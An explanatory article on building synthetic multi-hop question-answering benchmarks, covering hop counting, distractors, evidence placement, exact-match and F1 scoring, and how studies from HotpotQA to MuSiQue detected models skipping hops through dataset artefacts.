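# Synthetic multi-hop question-answering benchmarks: controlling hops, distractors and evidence placement, and the known pitfalls

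## What a multi-hop question is and how a test is assembled

Answering a multi-hop question requires combining two or more separate facts. Researchers use such questions to try to measure reasoning in language models, the systems behind chatbots, because the answers are short and easy to mark, and no single sentence in the text should be enough to work them out. A benchmark is a fixed set of these questions with a rule for scoring the answers. In a synthetic benchmark, a program generates the questions and often the text around them.

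Here is a small invented example. A model receives five sentences:

- Ines Corvo designed the Larkspur lighthouse.
- Ines Corvo studied at Tellmouth College.
- Dov Marchetti runs Tellmouth College.
- Ines Corvo taught at Quenby College.
- Ruth Okafor runs Quenby College.

The question is: who runs the college where the designer of the Larkspur lighthouse studied? The answer is Dov Marchetti.

Answering the question takes three hops. A hop uses one fact to get from a known entity (a person, place or thing) to the next. Here the hops go from the lighthouse to Corvo, from Corvo to Tellmouth College, and from the college to Marchetti. Corvo and Tellmouth College are bridge entities, intermediate answers that one hop produces and the next hop starts from. Neither name appears in the question. The first three sentences are the gold evidence, the text that the designer intends the model to use.

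The two sentences about Quenby College are distractors, which means they aren't needed for the answer and may mislead. They are hard distractors because they copy the wording of the gold evidence almost exactly. They also link together, so a model that treats "taught" as if it were "studied" follows them to Ruth Okafor, a complete but wrong answer. A chain of distractor facts that leads to such an answer is a competing path. Three pages about lighthouse lamps, added only to make the text longer, would be padding. The context is everything the model gets to read, whether gold evidence, distractors or padding.

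If we delete the sentence about Ruth Okafor, only one person in the remaining text runs a college, so a model can answer correctly without finding out who designed the lighthouse. This is a shortcut, a way to reach the right answer that skips at least one intended hop. The question and the gold evidence have not changed, so whether the question takes three hops or one depends on what else is in the context.

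### What counts as a hop

The literature uses "hop" more loosely than the example suggests. In *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*, Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022) note that a hop is a move between documents in some datasets and between paragraphs of one long document in others. *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (2023) counts the pieces of text a question needs rather than the inferences. By that count, putting Corvo's design work and her studies in one paragraph would remove a hop, even though the reasoning would stay the same.

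Counting facts avoids that problem but creates another, because a single word can stand for several steps, so a short question can need a long chain. *PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, 2025) generates invented worlds of families, with articles that give only immediate relations such as sibling and son. "Nephew" therefore takes two steps, and "second cousin" takes five.

Mavi and colleagues also give a formal definition. A question is multi-hop over a collection of passages *C* if some set of *k* passages from *C*, with *k* > 1, entails the answer. They require *k* > 1 to exclude questions that one passage can answer, but read strictly, the definition still admits them, because that passage paired with any other also entails the answer. Designers want a question that no smaller set of passages can answer. This is much harder to guarantee because it depends on all the text in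 the context, not only the gold evidence.

### Chains and comparisons

The lighthouse question is a chain question, in which each hop needs the result of the hop before it. A comparison question, such as "Which has more students, Tellmouth College or Quenby College?", needs two facts that can be found independently. It has no bridge entity because the question already names both colleges.

Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HOTPOTQA*, introduced comparison questions to text-based tests. An apparent comparison such as "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" can be answered from the article on Iron Maiden alone, so they added yes/no questions that require both articles, such as whether the two bands come from the same country. When they sorted 100 of their questions by hand, 42 were chains through a bridge entity and 27 were comparisons. Another 15 required finding something with two properties,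 such as a former Pittsburgh Pirates player nicknamed "The Cobra".

The shapes can also combine. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen et al., 2020) includes "bridge-comparison" questions, such as which of two films has the director who was born first. The model has to find each film's director, then each director's date of birth, and then compare the dates.

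Chains have two advantages for a test designer. The designer can lengthen them one fact at a time, and a blind guess is rarely right, whereas a guess between two colleges is right half the time.

### Exact match and F1

*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a reading test built on single paragraphs, defined the two scores that HotpotQA and its successors adopted. Both scores ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the".

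Exact match gives 1 to an answer that is identical to a reference answer, ignoring punctuation, and 0 to anything else. Suppose four models answer the lighthouse question with "Dov Marchetti", "Dov Marchetti." (with a full stop), "Principal Dov Marchetti" and "Ruth Okafor". The scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the average is 50%.

F1 gives credit for overlapping words. Precision is the share of the model's words that belong to the reference answer, recall is the share of the reference answer's words that the model produced, and F1 combines them:

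F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For "Principal Dov Marchetti", two of the three words match the reference, so precision is 2/3. Both reference words appear in the answer, so recall is 1. F1 is then (2 × 2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8. Under F1, the four answers score 1, 1, 0.8 and 0, an average of 70%. If a question has several reference answers, we use the score for the best match.

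Exact match can mark an essentially correct answer wrong. On SQuAD, people scored 77.0% by exact match and 86.8% by F1, and Rajpurkar and colleagues attributed most of the mismatches to inessential words, as in "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". F1, however, can give partial credit to a wrong answer. "Ruth Marchetti" would earn 0.5 for sharing one word with the correct two-word name, even though no such person exists.

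That matters in invented worlds where whole families share a surname. PhantomWiki's questions can have several correct answers, and its F1 counts complete answers instead of words, so it isn't directly comparable with word-level F1 scores from other papers. If a person has three nephews and the model lists two of them plus one wrong name, precision and recall are both 2/3, and so is F1.

### Text supplied and text searched for

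In the lighthouse example, the model is given all the text. In other tests, the model or a search program working with it must first find the text. Mavi and colleagues call the first setting closed-domain and the second open-domain.

HotpotQA has both a distractor setting and a full-wiki setting. In the distractor setting, each question comes with two gold paragraphs and eight others returned by a word-matching search of Wikipedia for that question. In the full-wiki setting, the system has to search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles. The baseline model of Yang and colleagues scored an F1 of 59.0 in the distractor setting and 34.4 in the full-wiki setting. Nearly all of the loss was on questions with a bridge entity. On the development questions, F1 fell from 59.1 to 30.4 for bridge questions and from 55.1 to 50.7 for comparison questions. Bridge questions lose more because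 they leave out the name of the bridge entity, while comparison questions usually contain both names the system needs to search for.

A low score on a search test can mean that the system failed to find the facts or failed to join them. Much current work still uses search tests. The experiments in *CORE* (2026) use BrowseComp-Plus, which has 830 questions over a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents. In *AgentHop* (2026), the model starts from one scientific paper and follows citations through a neighbourhood averaging 311 papers. PhantomWiki can be used for search tests or for tests that supply all the text in the prompt. The articles about a small invented world fit in the prompt, but with about 1,000 fictional people they exceed a context window of 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the model has to search.

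Supplying the text suits a controlled experiment because the designer decides exactly what the model reads and in what order. In a search test, that depends on the model's queries, so the designer can't fix the number of distractors or the position of the evidence in advance.

### Where the facts come from

Four older datasets set the pattern for the field, and all of them take their text from Wikipedia.

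*Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents* (Welbl, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2017) describes WikiHop, which starts from Wikidata, a database of facts in the form subject, relation, object. A program blanks out the object of a fact to make a question, such as "In which country are the Hanging Gardens of Mumbai?" It then follows links from article to article, collecting documents that lead to the right answer and to wrong candidates of the same type. The model picks its answer from the list of candidates. WikiHop has 51,318 questions.

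For HotpotQA, crowd workers looked at pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, most of them joined by a hyperlink, and wrote questions meant to require both. They also marked the sentences they had relied on. This produced 112,779 examples.

Ho and colleagues built 2WikiMultiHopQA from Wikidata. They used hand-made templates and 28 logical rules (for example, a father's father is a grandfather) to turn its facts into 192,606 questions, each with ten paragraphs from Wikipedia summaries.

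In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues built multi-hop questions from single-hop questions in five existing datasets. They joined two questions whenever the answer to one appeared in the other. Trained models then filtered out pairs in which the later question could be answered without the earlier one, and crowd workers wrote each remaining pair as a single question. MuSiQue has 24,814 questions of two to four hops, each paired with 20 paragraphs.

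Using real facts causes two problems. First, the model may already know them. Gong and colleagues give the example of Mozart's date of birth, where a correct answer doesn't show whether the model read it, deduced it or remembered it. Second, the designer did not write the text and so cannot be sure what else it contains. Mavi and colleagues consider a question about who was president of the United States in the year the Second World War began. Answering it should require one passage that dates the war and another that names the president in 1939, but a third passage may well connect the president to the war directly.

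In a fully synthetic test, the designer makes up the facts. The PhantomWiki program generates family trees, friendships, jobs and hobbies, and uses fixed sentence templates to turn them into short articles. A grammar builds the questions, and a logic program works out every correct answer from the same facts. Gong and colleagues tried having a language model write the articles, but went back to templates after finding factual errors. Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, describe data of this kind as verifiable by construction, and acknowledge that its language is plain and repetitive. PhantomWiki's questions also sound unnatural, and a typical one asks for the nephew of the friend of the person with a certain hobby.

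### Three settings and one question

Because the designer knows every fact and where it appears, they can adjust the number of hops, the distractors (how many, and how similar to the evidence), and the placement of the evidence. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning...*, built a test around all three, and their procedure shows how such a test is assembled.

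One test is built from templates such as "person A wrote book B" and "book B became film C". Its designers fill the templates with entities to make a chain, then generate a question that links its two ends. For distractors, they put other entities of the same type into the same templates. They place the gold sentences, which state the facts in the chain, at fixed points in the context, deliberately out of order, and fill the gaps with shuffled distractors. They then pad the context to a target length between 500 and 10,000 tokens. The test has 7,200 questions, with 300 for each combination of hop count (one to four) and context length (six options).

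Their three-hop layout, applied to the lighthouse example, would put Corvo's studies a quarter of the way through the text, Marchetti's job at the halfway point, and the lighthouse at three quarters. Anyone reading from front to back would read about the college before having a reason to care about it.

Tests are assembled this way to check whether a model joins the facts, but a correct answer need not show that it did. Trivedi and colleagues explain why with a short calculation. Suppose a model gets any single hop right with probability *p*, independently of the others. It then completes a chain of *k* hops with probability at most *p*^*k*. If it can also answer the last hop without the earlier results with probability *r*, it can skip the earlier hops and succeed with probability *r*, however long the chain is.

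If each hop succeeds with probability *p* = 0.9, all three lighthouse hops succeed about 73% of the time. If Marchetti is the only person in the text who runs a college, skipping to the end could succeed up to 90% of the time, so the shortcut beats the full chain. With Ruth Okafor back in the text, the shortcut becomes a guess between two people and succeeds 50% of the time. The full chain is now the better strategy, which is the condition that Trivedi and colleagues want a dataset to meet (*r* < *p*^*k*). But with seven hops, the full chain succeeds only 48% of the time, slightly less often than the shortcut. On this simple model, a designer who adds hops without adding rival answers can end up rewarding the shortcut.

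*REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) names three ways a model can get around the intended chain: it recalls the answer from training, finds a shorter path that the designer overlooked, or follows a surface cue. Tao and colleagues gave three recent models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max) questions from the older datasets with the full text. Average accuracy was 87.4% on MuSiQue, 81.2% on HotpotQA and 88.6% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Those figures alone don't show how much of the success came from joining facts. Tao and colleagues therefore remove one piece of gold evidence at a time and count how often a correct answer turns wrong, which they call the Behavioral Necessity Rate (BNR). A model that still answers "Dov Marchetti" without the sentence about where Corvo studied did not need that sentence.

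## How models skip hops in the older datasets

Within a year of HotpotQA's release (Yang et al., 2018), three groups had shown that models could answer much of it without combining any facts. This was partly because of the order in which the dataset was built. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, point out that the crowd workers saw only the two gold paragraphs when they wrote a question. The eight distractors were added later, so nobody had checked that the question still needed both gold paragraphs once all ten were present. This left the dataset full of artefacts, unintended regularities that give answers away.

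### Only one candidate of the right type

One HotpotQA question asks for the former name of the animal that a Congolese nature reserve, the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala, exists to protect. Answering it is meant to take two hops, from the reserve to the bonobo and then to the bonobo's former name, the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs provided describes an animal, so a reader can ignore the reserve and copy the former name from that paragraph.

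Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) give the example in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, where they sorted 100 of HotpotQA's bridge questions by hand, taking the surrounding paragraphs into account.

| Verdict | Questions | Example (paraphrased) |
|---|---|---|
| Needs both hops | 27 | In which city is the university where Ralph Hefferline taught psychology? |
| One hop is enough because the distractors are weak | 35 | Which government post did the actress who played Corliss Archer hold? |
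| One hop is enough because part of the question is redundant | 26 | Which industrialist, the "father of modern American shipbuilding", founded Kaiser Ventures? |
| Never had a second hop | 8 | When did a certain album by the band Poison come out? |
| Wrong or ambiguous answer key | 4 | |

Most of the 35 questions with weak distractors work like the bonobo question. For example, only one actress in the ten paragraphs held a government post, so a model can find the answer without identifying which film she was in. The Hefferline question still requires multiple hops because its distractors mention several universities.

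Min and colleagues tested how well a model could do using only the type of answer expected by cutting every question to five words, beginning with the question word. The Corliss Archer question becomes "What government position was held". Their model's F1 dropped from 67.1 to 52.1, a modest loss given that most of the shortened questions no longer identify the person or thing they are about.

### Wording that gives the sentence away

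Another HotpotQA question says that the Oberoi family is part of a hotel company and asks which city the company's head office is in. One gold paragraph contains the sentence "The Oberoi Group is a hotel company with its head office in Delhi." A model can find this sentence by matching "hotel company" and "head office", without using the other gold paragraph, which links the family to the Oberoi Group. *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning* (Chen and Durrett, 2019) gives this as a typical case.

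Jiang and Bansal looked for the same weakness in 50 bridge questions and found it in 26. One of the 26 is what the IFFHS, a football statistics body, voted goalkeeper Kasper Schmeichel's father to be in 1992. Only one sentence in the text mentions an IFFHS vote in 1992, so a model can answer without knowing who the father is.

They recommend keeping the last part of a question vague, so that it shares few words with the answer sentence. Their model is the Corliss Archer question, which Min and colleagues list as answerable in one hop. The phrase "What government position" offers few words to match, but it names a type of answer, and the text mentioned only one actress who had held such a position. A designer who prevents word matching can easily leave a question that is answerable from the answer type alone, and vice versa.

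### Questions that one passage answers

A model can answer "Who produced the film that was Jennifer Kent's directorial debut?" from one gold paragraph, because one sentence in it describes *The Babadook* as Kent's debut and names the producers. The question appears to need two hops, from Kent to the film and from the film to its producers. Jiang and Bansal note that no distractor can remove this shortcut without contradicting the text. They also found no HotpotQA question for which a distractor supplied all the evidence, since a Wikipedia article on one subject rarely gives details about another.

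Redundant facts also let a reader skip a hop. Kaiser Ventures had a single founder, so a reader who finds the founder's name can ignore the question's clue about shipbuilding. In Min and colleagues' sample of 100 questions, 26 had redundant facts like this and eight never had a second hop. These 34 questions would stay single-hop in any context. Better distractors could have helped only with another 35.

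### Answers from memory

"Who was born first, Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively?" is a HotpotQA question that does require two facts. Min and colleagues found that a model reading one paragraph at a time did little better than chance on questions of this kind. But a model that learned in training that Conan Doyle was a Victorian and that Lively was born in the 1930s can answer without any text. Parametric knowledge is the term for what a model learned in training, as opposed to what it reads in the context.

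The experiments of 2019 hardly examined whether models answer from memorized facts. The closest thing to an early measurement comes from Trivedi and colleagues, who trained a model to answer from the question alone. It reached an F1 of 19.6 on HotpotQA and 27.0 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, partly through guessing, because a comparison question offers only two options. The models of 2026 were trained on far more text about Conan Doyle than those of 2019, which is one reason designers of synthetic tests invent their entities.

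### The experiments of 2019

Chen and Durrett built a model that scores each sentence separately against the question, so it can't follow a chain between sentences. It picked a sentence containing the answer for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions and 66.1% of WikiHop questions, compared with about 5% and 7% for a random choice. On SQuAD, where few questions need more than one sentence, it succeeded on 88.0%. Picking the sentence is easier than answering, because one sentence may contain several plausible names. Chen and Durrett acknowledge that their HotpotQA figure may be too generous for that reason.

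Min and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to produce answers to HotpotQA questions from one paragraph at a time. For each paragraph, the model outputs an answer and a score for how likely the paragraph is to contain no answer. The final answer comes from the paragraph with the lowest "no answer" score. This model reached an F1 of 67.1, while the best systems on the public leaderboard, some of them designed to combine paragraphs, scored just under 70.

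Graduate students in language processing also took the test, answering 200 bridge questions with one gold paragraph missing. They saw only the paragraph containing the answer and the eight distractors, and scored an F1 of 82.1. A separate group with all ten paragraphs scored 87.4, so removing a paragraph that the questions supposedly depended on lowered F1 by about five points. The students did better than the hand count would suggest, since it found only 69 of 100 questions answerable in a single hop. Some of the difference may come from lucky guesses between two or three names of the right type.

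Jiang and Bansal wanted to know whether models really used the word-matching shortcut, and they tested this by planting rivals to the answer sentence. One question concerns the headquarters of the company where the singer Sachin Warrier once worked as a software engineer. The company is Tata Consultancy Services, the answer is Mumbai, and no distractor mentions a headquarters. To make a rival, their program:

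1. copied the gold paragraph about Tata;
2. changed "Mumbai" to "Delhi";
3. replaced the company's name with an unrelated title from the dataset, "Valencia Street Circuit".

The copy matches the question's wording as well as the original does, but nothing connects it to Warrier. The third step is essential because if the copy were still about Tata, the text would contain two complete chains and two defensible answers. Jiang and Bansal checked 50 of the altered examples by hand and found none in which the planted answer was also defensible.

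When planted documents replaced some of the ordinary distractors, exact match for HotpotQA's baseline model fell from 42.3% to 26.7%. The model now got some questions wrong that it had answered correctly before, and in 96.3% of these cases its new answer included text from a planted document.

Min and colleagues made harder distractors another way. For each question, they chose the eight paragraphs out of 50 search results that their BERT model rated most likely to contain the answer. With these distractors, the model's F1 fell from 67.1 to 46.8.

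Both groups then retrained their models on text with the new distractors, and each model recovered about two thirds of its lost score, the BERT model reaching 60.1 and the HotpotQA baseline 37.7%. The baseline reads all the paragraphs together, so part of its recovery could come from joining facts. The BERT model can't join paragraphs, so it must have found new cues within single paragraphs, and many of the questions still didn't need both hops. A drop in score after a change of distractors is therefore weak evidence that a dataset has become multi-hop, at least until someone has retrained a single-hop model on the new version.

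### Cues that need training and cues that don't

*A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner et al., 2022) defines shortcuts as statistical correlations in the data that let a model score well without acquiring the intended knowledge. This definition fits the models of 2019, which were trained on tens of thousands of questions from a dataset before the test. A chatbot that answers from a prompt has not been trained this way, although its training text may have included public datasets. Some artefacts in the older datasets are of little use to it, but others work as well as they did for the 2019 models.

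WikiHop has the clearest examples of cues that a model must learn from the dataset. While building it, Welbl and colleagues noticed that when the article on London was among the documents, the answer was likely to be "United Kingdom", whatever the question. A program using only such pairings could have scored 74.6%. They therefore discarded every question that included a document and a candidate answer if that candidate had been the correct answer alongside that document more than 20 times. This reduced the training set from about 528,000 questions to 44,000. They also limited any one answer to 0.1% of the dataset, because the answer to most "country" questions had been the United States.

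These measures were not enough to prevent shortcuts. Chen and Durrett trained a model that was given only the question and the list of candidate answers, about 20 on average, and none of the documents. It chose correctly 59.7% of the time, while one published system that used the documents had scored 56.0%. Some questions can be answered this way even without training. For one about a man's employer, only one candidate was an organisation that could have employed him.

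Trivedi and colleagues trained a model to identify the gold paragraphs among each question's ten paragraphs without seeing the question. It reached an F1 of 67.6 on HotpotQA and 92.0 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Without a question, no paragraph is more relevant than another, so the model must have learned some regularity that distinguishes gold paragraphs from distractors.

The graduate students are a better guide to present-day chatbots than the BERT model is. They had not practised on HotpotQA and so had not learned these regularities, yet they still answered most questions with a gold paragraph missing. Types, repeated wording and redundant clues are all visible on the page, and a large pretrained model can use them as the students did. It can also draw on a much larger memory than any student's. The deletion tests that Tao and colleagues ran in 2026 fit this picture, as current models often still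 answered HotpotQA and MuSiQue questions after a piece of gold evidence was removed.

### How MuSiQue tried to enforce the chain

Trivedi and colleagues designed MuSiQue (2022) to block these shortcuts. They illustrate the problem with a HotpotQA question about the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. A model is supposed to identify the author, Kurt Vonnegut, first, but it can skip that hop because the text describes only one person as best known for a satirical novel.

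Because they built their questions from single-hop parts, they could test each part for this fault before joining it to another. In the lighthouse example, the test removes the bridge entity from the last part, "Who runs Tellmouth College?", leaving "Who runs ___?" Trained models then receive this incomplete question with the gold paragraph and nine distractors. If they still answer "Dov Marchetti", the last hop doesn't depend on the earlier ones, and the pair is rejected. Only 26.5% of the later questions passed.

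A second filter targeted questions that models could answer from memory. Models tried to answer the first question of each pair without any text, and Trivedi and colleagues dropped the question if the average F1 between the models' answers and the correct answer was 0.5 or more. About three quarters of the first questions passed.

A search program then chose the distractors by looking for paragraphs that resembled the single-hop questions with their bridge entities removed. It searched only among paragraphs that were gold evidence for other single-hop questions, so that gold paragraphs and distractors would look alike. With 20 paragraphs per question and distractors from the whole of Wikipedia, a model that never saw the question identified the gold paragraphs with an F1 of 66.4, but its F1 was 0 when the distractors came from the restricted pool.

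Finally, they made sure that the training and test sets shared no single-hop questions, answers to those questions, or gold paragraphs. This did more than any other step to keep scores down. When they split the questions at random instead, the F1 of a model limited to one paragraph rose from 32.0 to 85.1. Leaving out the filter for disconnected questions raised the model's F1 to 59.2.

The table gives answer F1 on the three datasets, with each model trained on about 20,000 questions from the dataset in question.

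| Who or what answers | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| Best model with all the text | 74.9 | 79.8 | 49.8 |
| Model limited to one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Model with the text but no question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| Model with the question but no text | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |

A stricter version of MuSiQue pairs every question with an unanswerable copy. The wording is the same, but the text no longer contains the answer to one of the question's single-hop parts. In the lighthouse example, the text might omit every sentence that mentions Tellmouth College. The correct response is then that the text doesn't contain the answer, but a model that simply looks for someone who runs a college would name Ruth Okafor.

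A model gets credit for its answer only if it also correctly labels each twin as answerable or unanswerable. Under this rule, the one-paragraph model's F1 on the test questions fell from 35.7 to 2.3, while the best full model's fell from 52.3 to 34.8. The twins also contain some errors. One of the researchers judged 50 examples by hand, and 45 of the verdicts matched the official label.

### What MuSiQue left open

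A single-paragraph F1 of 32.0 is half the equivalent score on HotpotQA, but still almost two thirds of the best full model's score on MuSiQue. One reason is that passing the filters shows only that certain models failed to find a shortcut, and the thresholds were a compromise between closing shortcuts and keeping enough questions. Trivedi and colleagues repeated the filtering on the finished validation questions with models trained on the final data. This would have rejected another 21% of the later questions and 12% of the first ones, and a stronger model might reject more.

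The memory filter also missed the last question in each chain, because it applied only to questions that lead to another hop. A model may therefore need the text to find the bridge entity but still give the final answer from memory. Larger models have more opportunity to do this.

The scores that Trivedi and colleagues report by number of hops also hint at skipping. One model they tested reads the question and all the paragraphs at once, and its F1 stayed around 42 whether the question had two hops or four. Another model, which breaks the question into parts and answers them in turn, scored 57.9 on two hops, 47.9 on three and 28.1 on four. Their calculation about skipping to the last hop predicts this difference, because the chance of completing a chain shrinks with every hop but the chance of a successful shortcut doesn't. Long and short questions may differ in other ways, so the flat scores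 don't prove that the first model was skipping hops.

### Faulty questions and keys

Some questions can't measure reasoning, because the question or its answer key is wrong. While preparing a sample of 80 MuSiQue questions, Tao and colleagues checked by hand those that at most two of nine models had answered correctly, and removed seven as defective.

One faulty question is "Who is the child of Mahmoud Mirza's father?" The answer key lists Ahmad Shah Qajar, but Mahmoud Mirza is also a child of his own father, and all nine models answered "Mahmoud Mirza". Another is "Bancroft's county borders what county?" Several counties qualify, but the key lists only Haliburton County, and an answer that names both Haliburton and another neighbouring county is marked wrong. A third question, with four hops, combines the coins of a Somali empire with the border of Thailand and makes no sense as a single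 question.

Building questions from parts makes such faults more likely, because each part may contain an error. If 3% of single-hop questions were faulty, about 11% of four-hop combinations would contain at least one faulty part. Trivedi and colleagues anticipated this and discarded single-hop questions that none of five trained models could get even partly right. This filter removes many questions with wrong answer keys, but it can't detect two sound questions that become ambiguous when joined, which is probably what happened in the Mahmoud Mirza example.

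Three current models averaged 94.9% on the remaining 73 questions, compared with 87.4% on the full set of 790. The comparison is biased in the models' favor because Tao and colleagues looked for faults only among questions that most models had failed. Even so, at this level of accuracy, wrong answer keys could account for many of the remaining errors.

HotpotQA has similar problems. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) audited samples from fifteen benchmarks, including 250 HotpotQA questions. They gave each question to several models and inspected it by hand if any model disagreed with the answer key. One HotpotQA question asks in which river a large African bovine bathes in the Mwabvi Wildlife Reserve. The key is "Buffalo", the bridge entity. A model that completes both hops and answers "the Mwabvi river" gets no credit.

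Other answer keys are correct but too narrow. For example, one key lists only "Salma Hayek Pinault" for the actress Salma Hayek, so an answer of "Salma Hayek" scores 0 by exact match and 0.8 by F1.

Vendrow and colleagues found problems with up to 30% of the examples in the three reading tests they audited (HotpotQA, SQuAD 2.0 and DROP), mostly questions with too many acceptable answers to list. Faults in the benchmarks caused between 77% and 91% of the models' apparent errors. The true number of faults may be higher, because the method misses any faulty question on which every model agrees with the answer key.

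The annotated chains can also be incomplete. *ConRAG* (2026) uses the chains in MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA to check whether search systems find the links between two entities. It counts every departure from the annotated chain as an error, even if the documents connect the entities by another valid route, so its scores are lower bounds.

Vendrow and colleagues found far fewer faults in three sets of program-generated logic puzzles. They rejected 9 of the 600 puzzles and found no wrong answer keys among the rest.

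## Tests of whether every hop is needed

Researchers test whether answering a question requires a piece of text by removing the text and asking the question again. The crudest test removes everything except the question, and the most precise removes a single fact.

### The question alone

In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) trained models on five reading datasets with either the question or the passage missing. One dataset was bAbI, a set of 20 tasks based on short, program-generated stories. On 14 of the tasks, models that never saw the question got more than half the answers right. In another result, cited in Ho and colleagues' survey, a model that saw only the questions scored 91% on one bAbI task, compared with 93% for the best ordinary model. Because the stories are invented, the models can't have remembered the facts. They had presumably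 learned which answers the program tends to produce.

When questions are about real people and places, the question-only test also measures what a model has memorized, and scores rise as models improve. The question-only model that Trivedi and colleagues trained on MuSiQue had an F1 of 4.6. *Hi-Q* (2026), a paper on search methods, reports an F1 of 21.7 for GPT-4o-mini and 37.6 for the larger GPT-5, which matched the answer key exactly on a quarter of the questions. Newer, stronger models would probably score higher. A filter against memorized answers therefore goes out of date, and designers who use real facts have to rerun it with each generation of models.

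### One passage at a time

A model that can't answer a question without any text may still need only one passage to answer it. Min et al. and Trivedi et al. test for this with one-paragraph models.

Gao and Marttinen (2026), in *MAVEN*, use a version of this test to clean training data. They use a second model to measure how hard the correct answer is to predict with no evidence, with all the gold evidence, and with each gold passage alone. They discard a question if a single passage achieves more than 80% of the reduction in prediction error that the full evidence achieves. For example, if the error is 2.0 with no evidence, 0.5 with all of it and 0.7 with the best single passage, that passage achieves 1.3 points of the 1.5-point reduction, or 87%, so the question is discarded.

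Their filter shows the second model only the gold evidence. It would probably discard the lighthouse question, because a reader who sees only "Dov Marchetti runs Tellmouth College" has just one person to name. The full text also mentions Ruth Okafor, who is another possible answer. A one-passage test is fairer if the model can choose from all the passages, including the distractors.

### What a pass or a failure means

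Two studies of a simpler task show how easily people can misread these tests. The task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In SNLI, a widely used dataset for this task, the second sentence alone often reveals the answer.

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes a version of SNLI with a code word added to each sentence, where the pair of code words gives the label. For example, A in the first sentence and B in the second meant "follows", A and F meant "contradicts", and A and D meant "neither". A model that sees only one sentence learns nothing about the label from its code word, but a model that sees both can get every answer right without understanding either sentence.

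They also found a natural case. A model that saw only the second sentence was right 70.1% of the time. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%, correcting 15% of the examples the one-sentence model got wrong. For instance, the model learned that "camera" with a crying child signals a contradiction, probably because children in photo captions tend to smile at the camera.

Multi-hop datasets can have the same problem. If a generator made all the gold passages for a question the same length, a model could find them by comparing passages, even though it couldn't identify a gold passage from its length alone. A low one-passage score can't rule out such artefacts.

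A high score on partial input can also be misread. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) chose sentence pairs that a model could solve from the second sentence alone, then edited the first sentence so that the correct answer changed. For example, the second sentence "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" was originally paired with a sentence in which the girl was walking an ox in a green field. In the edited version, she was riding it through the Sahara.

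A model trained on the original flawed data and given both sentences got between 75% and 90% of the edited examples right for seven of the eight kinds of edit, and 42% for the eighth. It had usually used the first sentence, although it could have scored well without it. Similarly, a high one-passage score on HotpotQA shows that a model could skip a hop, but not that a particular model does.

### Answers assembled from separate parts

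*Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to test particular models for disconnected reasoning ("DiRe"), which means using separate pieces of evidence without letting one guide the use of another.

Their example asks which country became independent when the Cold War started. One gold sentence dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and another dates India's independence to the same year. The test has three steps:

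1. Delete the Cold War sentence, ask the question, and record the model's answer and its confidence score.
2. Put that sentence back, delete the one about India, and ask again.
3. Keep whichever answer has the higher confidence score.

If India is the only country in the text that gains independence, the model may answer "India" with high confidence in the first step. The combined result is then correct, although the model was never given both facts together. Trivedi and colleagues count this as disconnected reasoning.

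A set of *k* gold facts can be divided into two groups in 2^(*k*−1) − 1 ways, so three facts give three divisions and four give seven. A model counts as having answered by disconnected reasoning if any division yields the correct answer.

XLNet, a language model from 2019, had an F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA. Trivedi and colleagues subtracted what it could score by disconnected reasoning, which left only 17.5 points. An older, simpler model with an F1 of about 60 had roughly the same amount left, so most of the apparent progress between the two models came from better use of separate facts. To check the method, they tested a version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time and so can't combine facts from different paragraphs. As expected, its score on the divided evidence was almost identical to its ordinary score.

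A dataset designer can also train a strong model on the divided evidence to measure how well it can score with disconnected reasoning. In the MuSiQue study, such a model reached an F1 of 68.8 on HotpotQA, 63.4 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 37.8 on MuSiQue. The MuSiQue score is about three quarters of the best ordinary model's score.

Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that the test can misclassify an answer when one of the facts comes from the model's memory. A model that has memorized when the Cold War began can combine that date with the sentence about India. Its answer joins two facts, but the test counts it as disconnected.

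### Deleting one piece of evidence at a time

The DiRe test gives one verdict per question and needs a confidence score for each answer. The Behavioral Necessity Rate (BNR) of Tao and colleagues needs only the answers. It is the share of single deletions that turn a correct answer wrong, worked out for each question and then averaged over the questions:

BNR = (1 / |*I*⁺|) × Σ over *i* in *I*⁺ of [(1 / |*H*ᵢ|) × Σ over *h* in *H*ᵢ of (1 − *D*ᵢₕ)]

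Here *I*⁺ is the set of questions the model answers correctly with the full text, and *H*ᵢ is the set of gold evidence pieces for question *i*. *D*ᵢₕ is 1 if the model still answers question *i* correctly without piece *h*, and 0 otherwise.

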